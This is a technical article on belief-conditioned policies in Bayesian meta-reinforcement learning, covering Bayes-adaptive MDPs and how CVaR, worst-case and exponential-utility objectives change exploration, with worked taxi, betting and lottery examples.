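# Belief-conditioned policies in Bayesian meta-reinforcement learning: exploration and robust exploitation

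## Acting in a task one does not yet know

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, the agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one from the same family. In Bayesian meta-RL, the agent also keeps a probability distribution over what the new task might be, called its belief, and updates it with each observation. A belief-conditioned policy chooses actions based on both this belief and the current situation.

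A belief-conditioned policy can handle uncertainty about its task by exploring, which means taking an action partly to learn from the result. It can also choose actions that turn out acceptably whichever task it faces, which is called robust exploitation. A trained policy's behavior depends on its training objective, how much time it has, and how valuable information is when things go badly.

### Tasks, training and testing

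The usual description of a single problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, write it as a tuple

$$M = (S, A, R, T, T_0, \gamma, H).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ gives the reward. An episode starts in a state drawn from $T_0$ and lasts $H$ steps, the horizon. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, and its return is the discounted sum of rewards. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. An agent that knows $T$ and $R$ faces a planning problem, which dynamic programming (working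 backwards from the last step) can solve if the problem is small.

Meta-RL involves a family of MDPs that usually share their states and actions but differ in their rewards or transitions. A task consists of the fixed but hidden facts that distinguish one MDP from another. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game whose track varies in slipperiness. The controls and the finishing line stay the same, but the effect of braking changes. The prior over tasks, $p(M)$, is the distribution from which tasks are drawn.

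Meta-training repeatedly draws a task from the prior, lets the agent act in it for a trial of one or more episodes, and adjusts the agent's parameters to increase the return over the trial. Meta-testing then puts the agent into a new task without identifying it. The parameters of a belief-conditioned policy can stay fixed at this point, because the belief changes with experience and the actions change with the belief. Designers still have to decide whether rewards from the early episodes count toward the objective. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses $K$ for the number of episodes at the start of a trial whose rewards are excluded. Excluding them encourages risk-taking, because mistakes in those episodes are not penalized. With $K = 0$, the agent has to collect reward while it is still learning about the task. The Bayesian theory below describes this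 case.

All of this assumes that the test task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, an assumption that *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly. Even when it holds, the designer seldom knows the distribution. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) starts from a limited number of tasks sampled from an unknown prior and treats performance on an unseen task as a question of generalisation. Beck and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse if some test tasks had zero probability under the training distribution.

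### What the agent does not know

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of a navigation system for a taxi service. Each morning the system does not know the traffic conditions. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which task holds, and the system can reduce it by learning during the day which roads are busy. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings also make journey times vary, however well the system knows the roads. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or chance within a known task.

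Suppose the taxi can take the ring road or drive through the centre. The ring road gets the passenger there on time with probability 0.55 on any day. The route through the centre does so with probability 0.8 if traffic there is clear that day and 0.4 if it is congested. The prior probability of a clear day is 0.3. A trip earns 1 if it is on time and 0 otherwise.

Uncertainty about whether today is clear is epistemic. Even on a clear day, one trip in five through the centre is late, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A single late arrival is therefore weak evidence of congestion, since a run of red lights can also cause it.

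The centre's overall chance of an on-time arrival is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, slightly below the ring road's 0.55. Exploitation means acting on what the agent already knows, so an exploiting taxi takes the ring road. A taxi that explores accepts the centre's lower odds because later trips would benefit if the day proved to be clear.

### Updating the belief

The belief is the posterior distribution over tasks, given the prior and the agent's experience so far. Bayes' rule produces it. Multiply the prior probability of each task by the probability of the observation under that task, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one. After one on-time trip through the centre,

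$$P(\text{clear} \mid \text{on time}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.24}{0.52} \approx 0.46.$$

A late trip would have given a posterior of 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125 instead. The first result has probability 0.52 and the second 0.48, and the average of the two posteriors with these weights is exactly 0.3, the prior. So before the trip, the agent cannot expect to become more optimistic or more pessimistic. Information has value only because the agent can act differently depending on the result.

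The same rule covers a whole run of experience. Writing $w$ for the task, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, derive

$$b_t(w) \;\propto\; p(w)\, p_0(s_0 \mid w) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} T(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, w)\, R(r_k \mid s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}, w),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of the first state and $R$ here gives the probability of each reward. The policy that chose the actions does not appear. It had no access to $w$, so its action probabilities are the same under every task and cancel out. The belief depends on what the agent did and saw, whatever its reasons for doing it, and experience gathered under an old policy is therefore still valid for computing a belief today.

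With only two kinds of day, one number is enough to represent the agent's belief. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities at all needs more numbers. For finite sets of states, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe a convenient belief built from counts, which is a Dirichlet distribution for each pair of state and action. The predicted probability of a next state is its count divided by the total for that pair, and each update adds one to the count of the next state that occurred. If two outcomes have counts of 4 and 2, the predicted probability of the first is 4/6. Seeing it once more changes the prediction to 5/7.

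### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The next step is to treat the belief as part of the state, which gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). Zintgraf and colleagues trace the idea to Bellman (1956), Martin (1967), and Duff and Barto (2002). Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point to early work in control theory on dual control, beginning with Feldbaum (1961), and take their count-based model from Duff (2002).

**State.** The new state is the pair $s^+ = (s, b)$ of the ordinary state and the belief. The literature calls it a hyper-state.

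**Transition.** The agent does not know the true transition function, so it averages over its belief. Once the next state and reward are in, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule with no further randomness:

$$T^+(s', b' \mid s, b, a, r) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[T(s' \mid s, a)\big]\; \delta\big(b' = \text{posterior after } a, r, s'\big).$$

The term $\delta$ puts all the probability on the belief that Bayes' rule produces. If the taxi's belief is 0.3, a trip through the centre changes it to 0.46 with probability 0.52 and to 0.125 with probability 0.48. A trip on the ring road leaves the belief at 0.3, because the ring road is the same on both kinds of day.

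**Reward.** The reward is likewise an expectation over the belief:

$$R^+(s, b, a, s', b') = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[R(s, a, s')\big].$$

Zintgraf and colleagues take this expectation under the updated belief $b'$, as we do here, while Beck and colleagues take it under the current belief. The choice does not affect the expected return because, as in the taxi example, the updated belief averaged over what the agent might observe equals the current belief.

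The horizon of the BAMDP, $H^+$, can be longer than the horizon of a single episode, $H$. If the agent is to do well over its first $N$ episodes in the new task, then $H^+ = N \times H$. The ordinary state resets at the end of each episode, but the belief carries over. In the taxi example, each trip is an episode and the day is the trial.

The objective is then the ordinary one, applied to the larger process:

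$$J^+(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t R^+(s^+_t, a_t, s^+_{t+1})\right].$$

The BAMDP is useful because the agent knows its dynamics even though it does not know the task. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that standard planning could therefore solve the BAMDP in principle. Learning is part of the dynamics, as one of the ways an action changes the state. Humplik and colleagues show that the agent can forget the details of its history and still act optimally, because the current state and the belief together are enough.

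The BAMDP is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the agent sees only part of the state. In a BAMDP the hidden part is the task, which stays fixed for the whole trial, whereas in a general POMDP the hidden part may change at every step.

### Bayes-optimal behaviour

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises $J^+$, and so has the highest expected return over tasks drawn from the prior. Working backwards through the taxi's BAMDP, without discounting, gives the following expected numbers of on-time trips. The third column assumes the taxi takes the centre on its first trip and chooses optimally from then on.

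| Trips in the day | Ring road throughout | Centre first | Taxi that knows the day's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.088 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 1.650 | 1.669 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 2.200 | 2.251 | 2.500 |

The Bayes-optimal taxi stays on the ring road if it has one or two trips to make, and tries the centre first if it has three. Trying the centre lowers the first trip's expected reward by 0.03, from 0.55 to 0.52. If the taxi arrives on time, the belief rises to 0.46 and the centre's chance of another on-time arrival rises to about 0.585, so the taxi goes back there. If it arrives late, it takes the ring road on every remaining trip. When one more trip follows, being able to choose the route based on the first result adds 0.52 × (0.585 − 0.55), or about 0.018, to the expected reward, which is less than the 0.03 lost. When two more trips follow, it adds about 0.049,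 which is more than the loss.

Zintgraf and colleagues describe the Bayes-optimal policy as reducing its uncertainty "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return within the horizon". A longer horizon makes information more valuable because there is more time to use it. The kind of information also matters. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Opening the cabinets can help the robot, but studying the decorations on the wall cannot, although both reduce uncertainty about the task. Similarly, Hoppmann and Scholz describe a racing driver on an unknown track who brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery it is, losing time in the first episode.

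The last column of the table is an upper bound, because an agent that knows the task never does worse on average than one that has to learn what it is. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* notes that the two can do equally well, for instance if the prior puts all its weight on the true model. "Optimal" here therefore means the best average performance, over tasks drawn from the prior, that an agent can achieve when it starts with only that prior.

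The calculation can be done by hand for the taxi example, but it is infeasible for most problems of interest. Zintgraf and colleagues name several obstacles. The designer typically does not know the form of the true reward and transition functions. The taxi example assumed exactly two kinds of day with known probabilities, which would not hold in a real city. Even when the form is known, the belief update may be intractable, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum or integral over every possible task. The count-based belief is an exception because it is easy to update.

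Planning is hard even when the agent has the correct posterior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues observe that in a count-based BAMDP, the number of reachable hyper-states can grow by a factor of $|S|$, the number of ordinary states, at each step. With ten states, that is roughly $10^{20}$ hyper-states after twenty steps. Practical methods therefore give up exactness. VariBAD, for example, trains neural networks to approximate the belief and to act on it.

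### Measuring the bad cases

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises average return across tasks, so it can do poorly on some of them. With three trips in the day, the Bayes-optimal policy for the taxi is to try the centre first, which gives an expected 2.26 on-time trips on a clear day and about 1.42 on a congested one. Taking the ring road every time would give 1.65 on either. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore does worse than the ring road on the seven days out of ten that are congested, but its gains on the other three give it a higher average overall. A designer who cares about the bad days needs a way to measure performance on them.

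Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are the standard measures. Both take a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Rigter and colleagues define them for a return $Z$ with cumulative distribution $F$, where higher returns are better:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\, du.$$

VaR is the highest return within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. CVaR is the mean return within that fraction, so unlike VaR, it depends on how low the returns below VaR are.

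If a policy earns 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 in ten equally likely tasks, its mean return is 5.5 and its minimum is 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth consists of the tasks that return 1 and 2, so VaR is 2 and CVaR is 1.5. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, 5.5, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ it equals the minimum, 1. CVaR is thus a more cautious measure when $\alpha$ is smaller.

When only part of a task's probability falls within the worst fraction $\alpha$, CVaR weights the task by that part alone. At $\alpha = 0.25$, this fraction includes all of the two worst tasks and half of the third, so CVaR is (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 0.25 = 1.8. CVaR is often described as the mean of all outcomes at or below VaR, but that description is reliable only for continuous distributions and would give 2 here.

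CVaR also has a second definition, its dual form, which looks quite different and gives the same number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

The weight $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. It can be thought of as chosen by an adversary who makes the mean as low as possible, but who can multiply any probability by at most $1/\alpha$ and must keep the total at one. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the cap is five. Each of the ten tasks starts with probability 0.1, so the adversary raises the two worst to 0.5 each and lowers the rest to zero, which gives a mean of 1.5. At $\alpha = 1$, the cap is one, so the adversary cannot change the distribution.

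Read this way, a policy's CVaR over tasks at level $\alpha$ is a lower bound on its true mean return even if the prior is wrong, provided that the true distribution gives no task more than $1/\alpha$ times the probability the designer assumed. In the example, the true mean return is at least 1.5 as long as no task is more than five times as common as the designer assumed.

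## Choosing between the average return and the worst share of tasks

A designer who uses CVaR to protect against bad cases has to choose whether to apply it to tasks, to the whole return including luck, or to each step of the value calculation. These choices produce different policies, and greater caution can make an agent explore less or more.

### The objectives in formulas

Let $Z$ be the return over a trial, and let $V_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid w, \pi]$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in task $w$. Good and bad luck within a task average out in $V_w$, so it varies only with the task. If $b$ is the belief at the start of the trial, the mean objective is

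$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[V_w(\pi)\big].$$

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises this quantity. The task-level tail objective replaces the mean over tasks with CVaR over tasks:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,w \sim b}\big[V_w(\pi)\big].$$

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call this Bayesian epistemic CVaR and credit Chen and colleagues (2018) with studying it first, for investment strategies. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, use the same objective for meta-RL. The total-return tail objective, which Rigter and colleagues apply to the BAMDP, takes CVaR over the return itself:

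$$\max_\pi\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z\big], \qquad w \sim b,\;\; Z \sim P(\cdot \mid w, \pi).$$

For example, suppose the return in every task is +10 or −10 by a fair coin flip, whatever the agent does. The expected return is 0 in each task, so the task-level CVaR is 0 at every $\alpha$. The total-return CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is −10, because the worst half of the outcomes are all lost flips. An agent with the total-return objective would therefore accept a certain loss of 9 to avoid this gamble, while an agent with the task-level objective would take the gamble to avoid a certain loss of 1.

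For any policy and $\alpha$, the total-return CVaR is at most the task-level CVaR, which is at most the mean. This follows from the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary reweights the outcomes to lower the average, multiplying any probability by at most $1/\alpha$. In the task-level version, the adversary can only make bad tasks more likely. In the total-return version, it can also make bad luck within a task more likely, so it can lower the average at least as much.

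The worst case over the belief set $\mathcal{W}$, the tasks the agent still considers possible, does not depend on their probabilities:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} V_w(\pi).$$

With finitely many tasks, this equals the task-level tail objective when $\alpha$ is at most the probability of the least likely task. The coin-flip gamble has a worst case of 0 here because returns are still averaged over the luck within each task.

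Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also consider a smoother kind of caution, based on an exponential utility function:

$$U_\beta(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[\exp\big(\beta\, V_w(\pi)\big)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}[V_w(\pi)] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{w \sim b}[V_w(\pi)].$$

The approximation holds when $\beta$ is close to zero. A negative $\beta$ penalises variation between tasks, and a positive one rewards it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the objective becomes the mean. Applying the same utility to $Z$ instead of $V_w$ would make the agent averse to bad luck as well. Unlike CVaR, this utility gives every task some weight, including the good ones.

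### Applying the risk measure at every step

The step-by-step risk objective puts the risk measure inside the Bellman equation, the recursion that defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, write it as

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho^{\alpha}_{w \sim b}\Big(\textstyle\sum_{s'} T_w(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')\Big) \Big\},$$

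where $\rho^\alpha$ is a risk measure such as CVaR or a quantile. The sum averages over the next state within each task, and $\rho^\alpha$ then summarises how that average varies across tasks.

Applying CVaR to each step separately can be more pessimistic than any single task justifies. Suppose two tasks are equally likely. One pays 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and the other pays 0 and then 1. The total is 1 in both, so the task-level CVaR is 1 at every $\alpha$. If the agent instead applies CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ to each payment, and holds its belief fixed while planning, it counts 0 for both steps. It plans for a different bad task on each step, although the true task cannot change.

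The belief in the formula stays fixed throughout the recursion. Song and colleagues update it when new data arrive, and change the quantile level as data accumulate. The belief can instead be part of the state, as in a BAMDP, so that each step of the recursion also accounts for learning. Shen's *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* takes this approach and applies CVaR at every step, where it covers both chance and uncertainty about the task.

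Applying CVaR once to the total return sometimes makes an agent more cautious than applying it at every step. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* compares the two in a game where each pump of a balloon either succeeds or bursts it. The optimal policies were more conservative with CVaR on the total. An agent using this version becomes more risk-averse after good luck, and while the balloon is intact, every pump so far has succeeded.

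### A case where caution stops exploration

Example A has two tasks, and the good one has probability 0.3. On each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1 in either task, and a risky action, which gives 3 in the good task and −1 in the bad one. Trying the risky action once reveals the task. Each task is deterministic, so the task-level and total-return tail objectives are the same when the agent follows a fixed plan.

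Over ten steps without discounting, an agent that never tries the risky action earns 10. An agent that tries it on the first step earns 30 in the good task, because it then repeats the action on every step. In the bad task it loses 1 and then collects 9 from the safe action, which totals 8. Its mean return is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6, which is more than 10, so an agent that maximises the mean return tries the risky action.

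Now take a tail optimiser and a horizon of $T$ steps. Trying once returns $3T$ in the good task and $T-2$ in the bad one. If $\alpha$ is at most 0.7, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains only the bad task, so the CVaR of trying is $T-2$, against $T$ for never trying. If $\alpha$ is above 0.7, the remaining $\alpha - 0.7$ comes from the good task, and trying is better when

$$\frac{0.7\,(T-2) + (\alpha - 0.7)\,3T}{\alpha} \;>\; T.$$

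Multiplying by $\alpha$ and collecting terms gives $2\alpha T > 1.4T + 1.4$, or

$$\alpha > 0.7\left(1 + \frac{1}{T}\right).$$

For ten steps, the threshold is 0.77. It falls towards 0.7 as the horizon grows but never reaches it, so an agent with $\alpha$ at or below 0.7 never explores, however long the horizon. No other policy would do better for this agent, because no policy can earn more than $T$ in the bad task, and the safe action already earns $T$.

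The same calculation can be read as planning with a more pessimistic prior. When $\alpha$ is above 0.7, the adversary in the dual form raises the probability of the bad task from 0.7 to $0.7/\alpha$, which leaves $1 - 0.7/\alpha$ for the good task. A mean optimiser tries the risky action whenever the good task's probability is above $1/(T+1)$, so any nonzero probability is enough if the horizon is long enough. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the good task has probability 0.125, so an agent with ten steps still explores. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the probability is zero, so the agent does not explore at any horizon.

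Exponential utility has a similar cut-off. With ten steps, the agent stops trying the risky action once $\beta$ falls below about −0.17, and below about −0.18 it doesn't try the action at any horizon. A negative $\beta$ caps the utility of gains, so a longer horizon can offset the loss of 2 in the bad task only up to a limit.

In the earlier taxi example, even slight caution is enough to stop the taxi exploring. With three trips in the day, the Bayes-optimal taxi tries the centre first, but a taxi optimising the task-level tail objective does so only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.97. Exploring raises the mean return by only 0.02, and a small extra weight on congested days removes that gain.

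A betting game in Rigter and colleagues' experiments shows the same pattern under the total-return objective. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, without knowing its probability of winning. Under the prior, that probability averages 10/11, but there is about a 7% chance that the odds are against the agent. The planner that maximised expected return finished with 59 on average, but with nothing in the worst 3% of runs. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the optimal policy kept the original 10. At $\alpha = 0.2$, where the tail also includes favourable odds, their planner did bet and averaged 47.

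Greenberg and colleagues observed a comparable change in trained agents. In their navigation task, an agent can reach its goal by a short bridge over an abyss or by a longer route, and rain makes the bridge more slippery in some tasks than in others. VariBAD, trained to maximize the average return, learned to try the bridge and occasionally fell. Agents trained for the worst 1% of tasks took the longer route. This is robust exploitation, since an agent taking the longer route doesn't need to find out how slippery the bridge is.

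### A case where caution pays for information

In example B, the agent must commit to one of two options. The right one gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives −10. One option is right with probability 0.7. Before committing, the agent can run a test that reveals which option is right, but running it gives a reward of −7.

Committing to the likelier option has a mean return of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Testing first and then choosing correctly returns 10 − 7 = 3 in both tasks, so a policy that maximises the mean return commits without testing. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the worst 30% of tasks are exactly those in which the likelier option is wrong. Committing then has a CVaR of −10, compared with 3 for testing, so a policy that maximises CVaR tests first.

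For $\alpha$ above 0.3, the CVaR of committing is

$$\frac{0.3 \times (-10) + (\alpha - 0.3) \times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{6}{\alpha},$$

which is below 3 whenever $\alpha < 6/7$, or about 0.86. Even a mildly cautious agent therefore pays for information that the mean optimiser declines. Exponential utility leads to the same reversal, at a $\beta$ of about −0.023.

An agent with the task-level tail objective can also protect itself by flipping a coin to choose between the options, which gives an expected return of 0 in both tasks and so a task-level CVaR of 0. That is better than −10 but worse than the 3 from testing, and the threshold of 6/7 does not change. However, the coin flip limits how much return the agent would give up for a perfect test. At $\alpha = 0.3$, a task-level agent would give up at most 10, whereas a total-return agent, which the coin flip does not protect, would give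 up as much as 20. The mean optimiser would give up at most 6.

The table compares the two examples, with ten steps in example A and the agent committing to the likelier option in example B.

| $\alpha$ | A: never try | A: try once | B: commit | B: buy the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14.6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 8 | −10 | 3 |

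At $\alpha = 0.9$ the agent explores in example A but commits without testing in example B. At $\alpha = 0.7$ it does the reverse. At $\alpha = 0.8$ it explores in both. The level of caution alone therefore does not determine how much an agent explores.

### What information is worth in the bad tasks

Under a tail objective, information is valuable to the extent that it improves the return in the bad tasks. The dual form makes this precise. Let $\pi_0$ be the best plan without exploration, and let $\xi_0$ be the adversary's weights that give this plan its CVaR. For any plan $\pi$ that explores,

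$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V_w(\pi)] - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V_w(\pi_0)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[\xi_0(w)\,\big(V_w(\pi) - V_w(\pi_0)\big)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the adversary can keep the weights $\xi_0$ when the agent explores, and changes them only if doing so lowers the agent's return further. Exploration can therefore help only if it raises the weighted average return in the tasks that made up the tail when the agent did not explore. If $\pi_0$ is already the best possible policy in each of those tasks, no information can raise the objective.

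In example A at $\alpha = 0.7$, the adversary can put all the weight on the bad task, where the safe action is already optimal, so exploration lowers the return there from 10 to 8. In example B at $\alpha = 0.3$, the adversary puts all the weight on the task where the agent would have chosen wrongly, and the test raises the return there from −10 to 3. A designer needs to know what the agent would do differently in the bad tasks if it recognised them, and whether that would gain more return than exploration loses.

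Much of the published evidence covers situations like example A. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's experiments give limited support to their conclusion that risk-averse policies explore less. In their gridworld, averaged over about 100 runs, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, and the clearest effect was that risk-seeking agents explored too much. In an option-pricing task, the agent with $\beta = -0.001$, which should be almost risk-neutral, was overly cautious, while agents with stronger risk aversion ($\beta = -0.01$ and $-0.1$) behaved much like a risk-neutral one.

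Their algorithms also plan as if the current belief will stay fixed, updating it only after acting, so they ignore the value of what an action might reveal. An agent that planned this way in example A would value the risky action at 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 = 0.2 per step and always choose the safe one, even at $\alpha = 1$. In example B it would see no benefit in the test. Studying how caution affects exploration requires an agent that plans for how its belief will change, as in a BAMDP.

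Economists have studied the same question in bandit problems, where a decision-maker chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021), the decision-maker does not fully trust any single probability distribution and assumes the worst one will hold if it continues with the risky option. This assumption lowers the value of experimenting.

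The opposite result appears in Novák and Willems (2018), in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*, and in the journal version by Keller, Novák and Willems (2019). A safe option makes payments of size $s$ at random times, on average one per unit of time. A risky option, if good, makes payments of size $h$ at rate $\lambda$, and if bad, never pays. A single payment therefore proves that it is good. With discount rate $r$ and a concave utility function $u$, the decision-maker chooses the risky option when its probability of being good is above

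$$p^* = \frac{(r/\lambda)\,u(s)}{(r/\lambda + 1)\,\big(\lambda u(h) - u(s)\big) + (r/\lambda)\,u(s)}.$$

A more risk-averse decision-maker needs a higher probability before trying the risky option if $h$ is larger than $s$, and a lower one if $h$ is smaller. With $s = 1$, $h = 0.25$, $\lambda = 10$ and $r = 1$, the threshold is about 0.057 for a risk-neutral decision-maker and 0.022 for one whose utility is the square root of each payment. With $h = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$ instead, the thresholds are 0.14 and 0.33. Novák and Willems note that the result of Chancelier, De Lara and De Palma (2009), in which risk aversion always favours the safe option, covers only the case where $h$ is larger than $s$.

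Their explanation is that frequent payments settle the uncertainty quickly and a risk-averse decision-maker likes removing future risk. But risk aversion enters the formula only through the ratio $u(h)/u(s)$. Concave utility makes small payments worth relatively more, and this alone moves the threshold. The result shows that risk aversion can increase experimentation, but the mechanism differs from that in example B, where a tail objective puts more weight on the task the agent would otherwise fail.

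### Caution, pessimism and free information

Since CVaR amounts to planning with worse probabilities, behaviour alone may not show whether an agent is cautious or pessimistic about its task. Shen ran into this problem when fitting a Bayes-adaptive model to 26 mice that could approach an unfamiliar object in an open arena. The model combines a prior belief about the danger of predators with CVaR at every step. The timid mice made short, cautious visits, and their fits combined low values of $\alpha$ with slow-changing priors under which longer visits were dangerous. In the model, such an animal never stays long enough to learn that the object is safe, which Shen calls self-censoring.

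The data could not show whether a mouse was timid because of a low $\alpha$ or a pessimistic prior. A lower $\alpha$ with a more optimistic prior fitted a timid mouse about as well as a higher $\alpha$ with a more pessimistic one. Varying the prior with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 could reproduce the whole range of behaviour, but varying $\alpha$ with a shared prior could not. The study is therefore good evidence that a belief-conditioned agent can fail to correct its own pessimism, but weaker evidence that a tail objective is the cause. A designer whose trained agent does not explore faces the same ambiguity, because either the objective or the prior could be responsible.

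A cautious agent that keeps revising its plan can prefer not to receive information, even when it is free. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) starts from a theorem by I. J. Good (1967). An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its belief correctly never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The theorem fails for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

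They describe a lottery with 100 tickets. The agent can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay $2,000 and the rest pay $1,000. By CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, the gamble is worth $980, so the agent takes the sure payment. If it could first learn whether its ticket is among the first eleven, it would switch to the gamble when it is, because the gamble's CVaR would then be about $1,636. Otherwise both choices pay $1,000. Looking first therefore leads to the same payments as the gamble, which the agent values at $980 in advance, so it would rather take the sure $1,000 without looking.

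The problem comes from applying CVaR again after the evidence arrives. As Campbell-Moore and Salow note, an agent that can commit to a plan has no reason to refuse free evidence, because it can plan to ignore it. A policy trained once on the return of the whole trial is committed in this sense, so free information cannot lower its best achievable CVaR. An agent that replans after every observation, using the same $\alpha$ for the remaining return, may avoid information for the same reason as the lottery player.

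### Choosing an objective for a use

The mean objective suits a system that meets many independent tasks with low stakes in each, because gains in some tasks make up for losses in others. They do so less reliably when the system acts only a few times. Yekkehkhany, Arian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risk-Averse Explore-Then-Commit Algorithms for Finite-Time Bandits* that the option with the highest expected reward is best when the choice is repeated endlessly, but may not be the one most likely to give the highest reward in a single use. For example, an option that pays 15 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 1.5. Over thousands of uses it pays more than a sure payment of 1 each time, but in nine single uses out of ten it pays less.

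The task-level tail objective is designed for an agent that acts many times in the same task, where good and bad luck average out but the task does not change. A taxi that makes a hundred trips on a congested day has a bad day even if its luck at the traffic lights averages out. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis give a similar reason for preferring this objective in autonomous driving, where they consider the systems nearly deterministic and think most of the uncertainty comes from missing information about the environment.

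Optimizing for the worst share of tasks also suits a service that should give every user acceptable results. Greenberg and colleagues treat each client as a task and observe that poor results for 10% of clients may put off others even when the average is high. A designer can set $\alpha = 0.1$ to focus on that 10%. Improvements for the other 90% then don't raise the objective as long as those clients stay outside the tail, so the designer should also check how much return they lose under the policy.

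The total-return tail objective is the better choice for a single high-stakes use, because the damage is the same whether a bad task or bad luck caused it. Rigter and colleagues make this argument about taxi passengers, who can face very long journeys when congestion and red lights coincide. However, the agent may give up a great deal of average return to protect itself against randomness it cannot reduce. Song and colleagues' step-by-step objective is meant for systems, such as public health interventions, that keep learning while in use and must avoid making many mistakes early on, when the agent's estimates are least reliable.

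The worst case over the belief set requires no probabilities for the tasks, which is useful when a designer has no reason to trust any particular prior. But it gives an unlikely task as much influence as a common one. In example A, it rules out exploration even if the good task has probability 0.99. It can also fail to distinguish between policies. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where a fatal outcome is sometimes unavoidable, so maximising the minimum return may give no meaningful result.

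Suppose 5% of tasks are hopeless, returning −100 whatever the agent does. In all the other tasks, one policy returns 5 and a second returns 2. Both policies have a worst case of −100, even though the first is better in 95% of tasks. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the task-level CVaR is −21.25 for the first policy and −23.5 for the second, so it favors the first. At $\alpha = 0.05$ or below, CVaR is −100 for both because the tail contains only hopeless tasks. A designer who chooses a small $\alpha$ therefore needs to know roughly how common the hopeless tasks are and set $\alpha$ above that share.

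## Learning a belief about the task from experience

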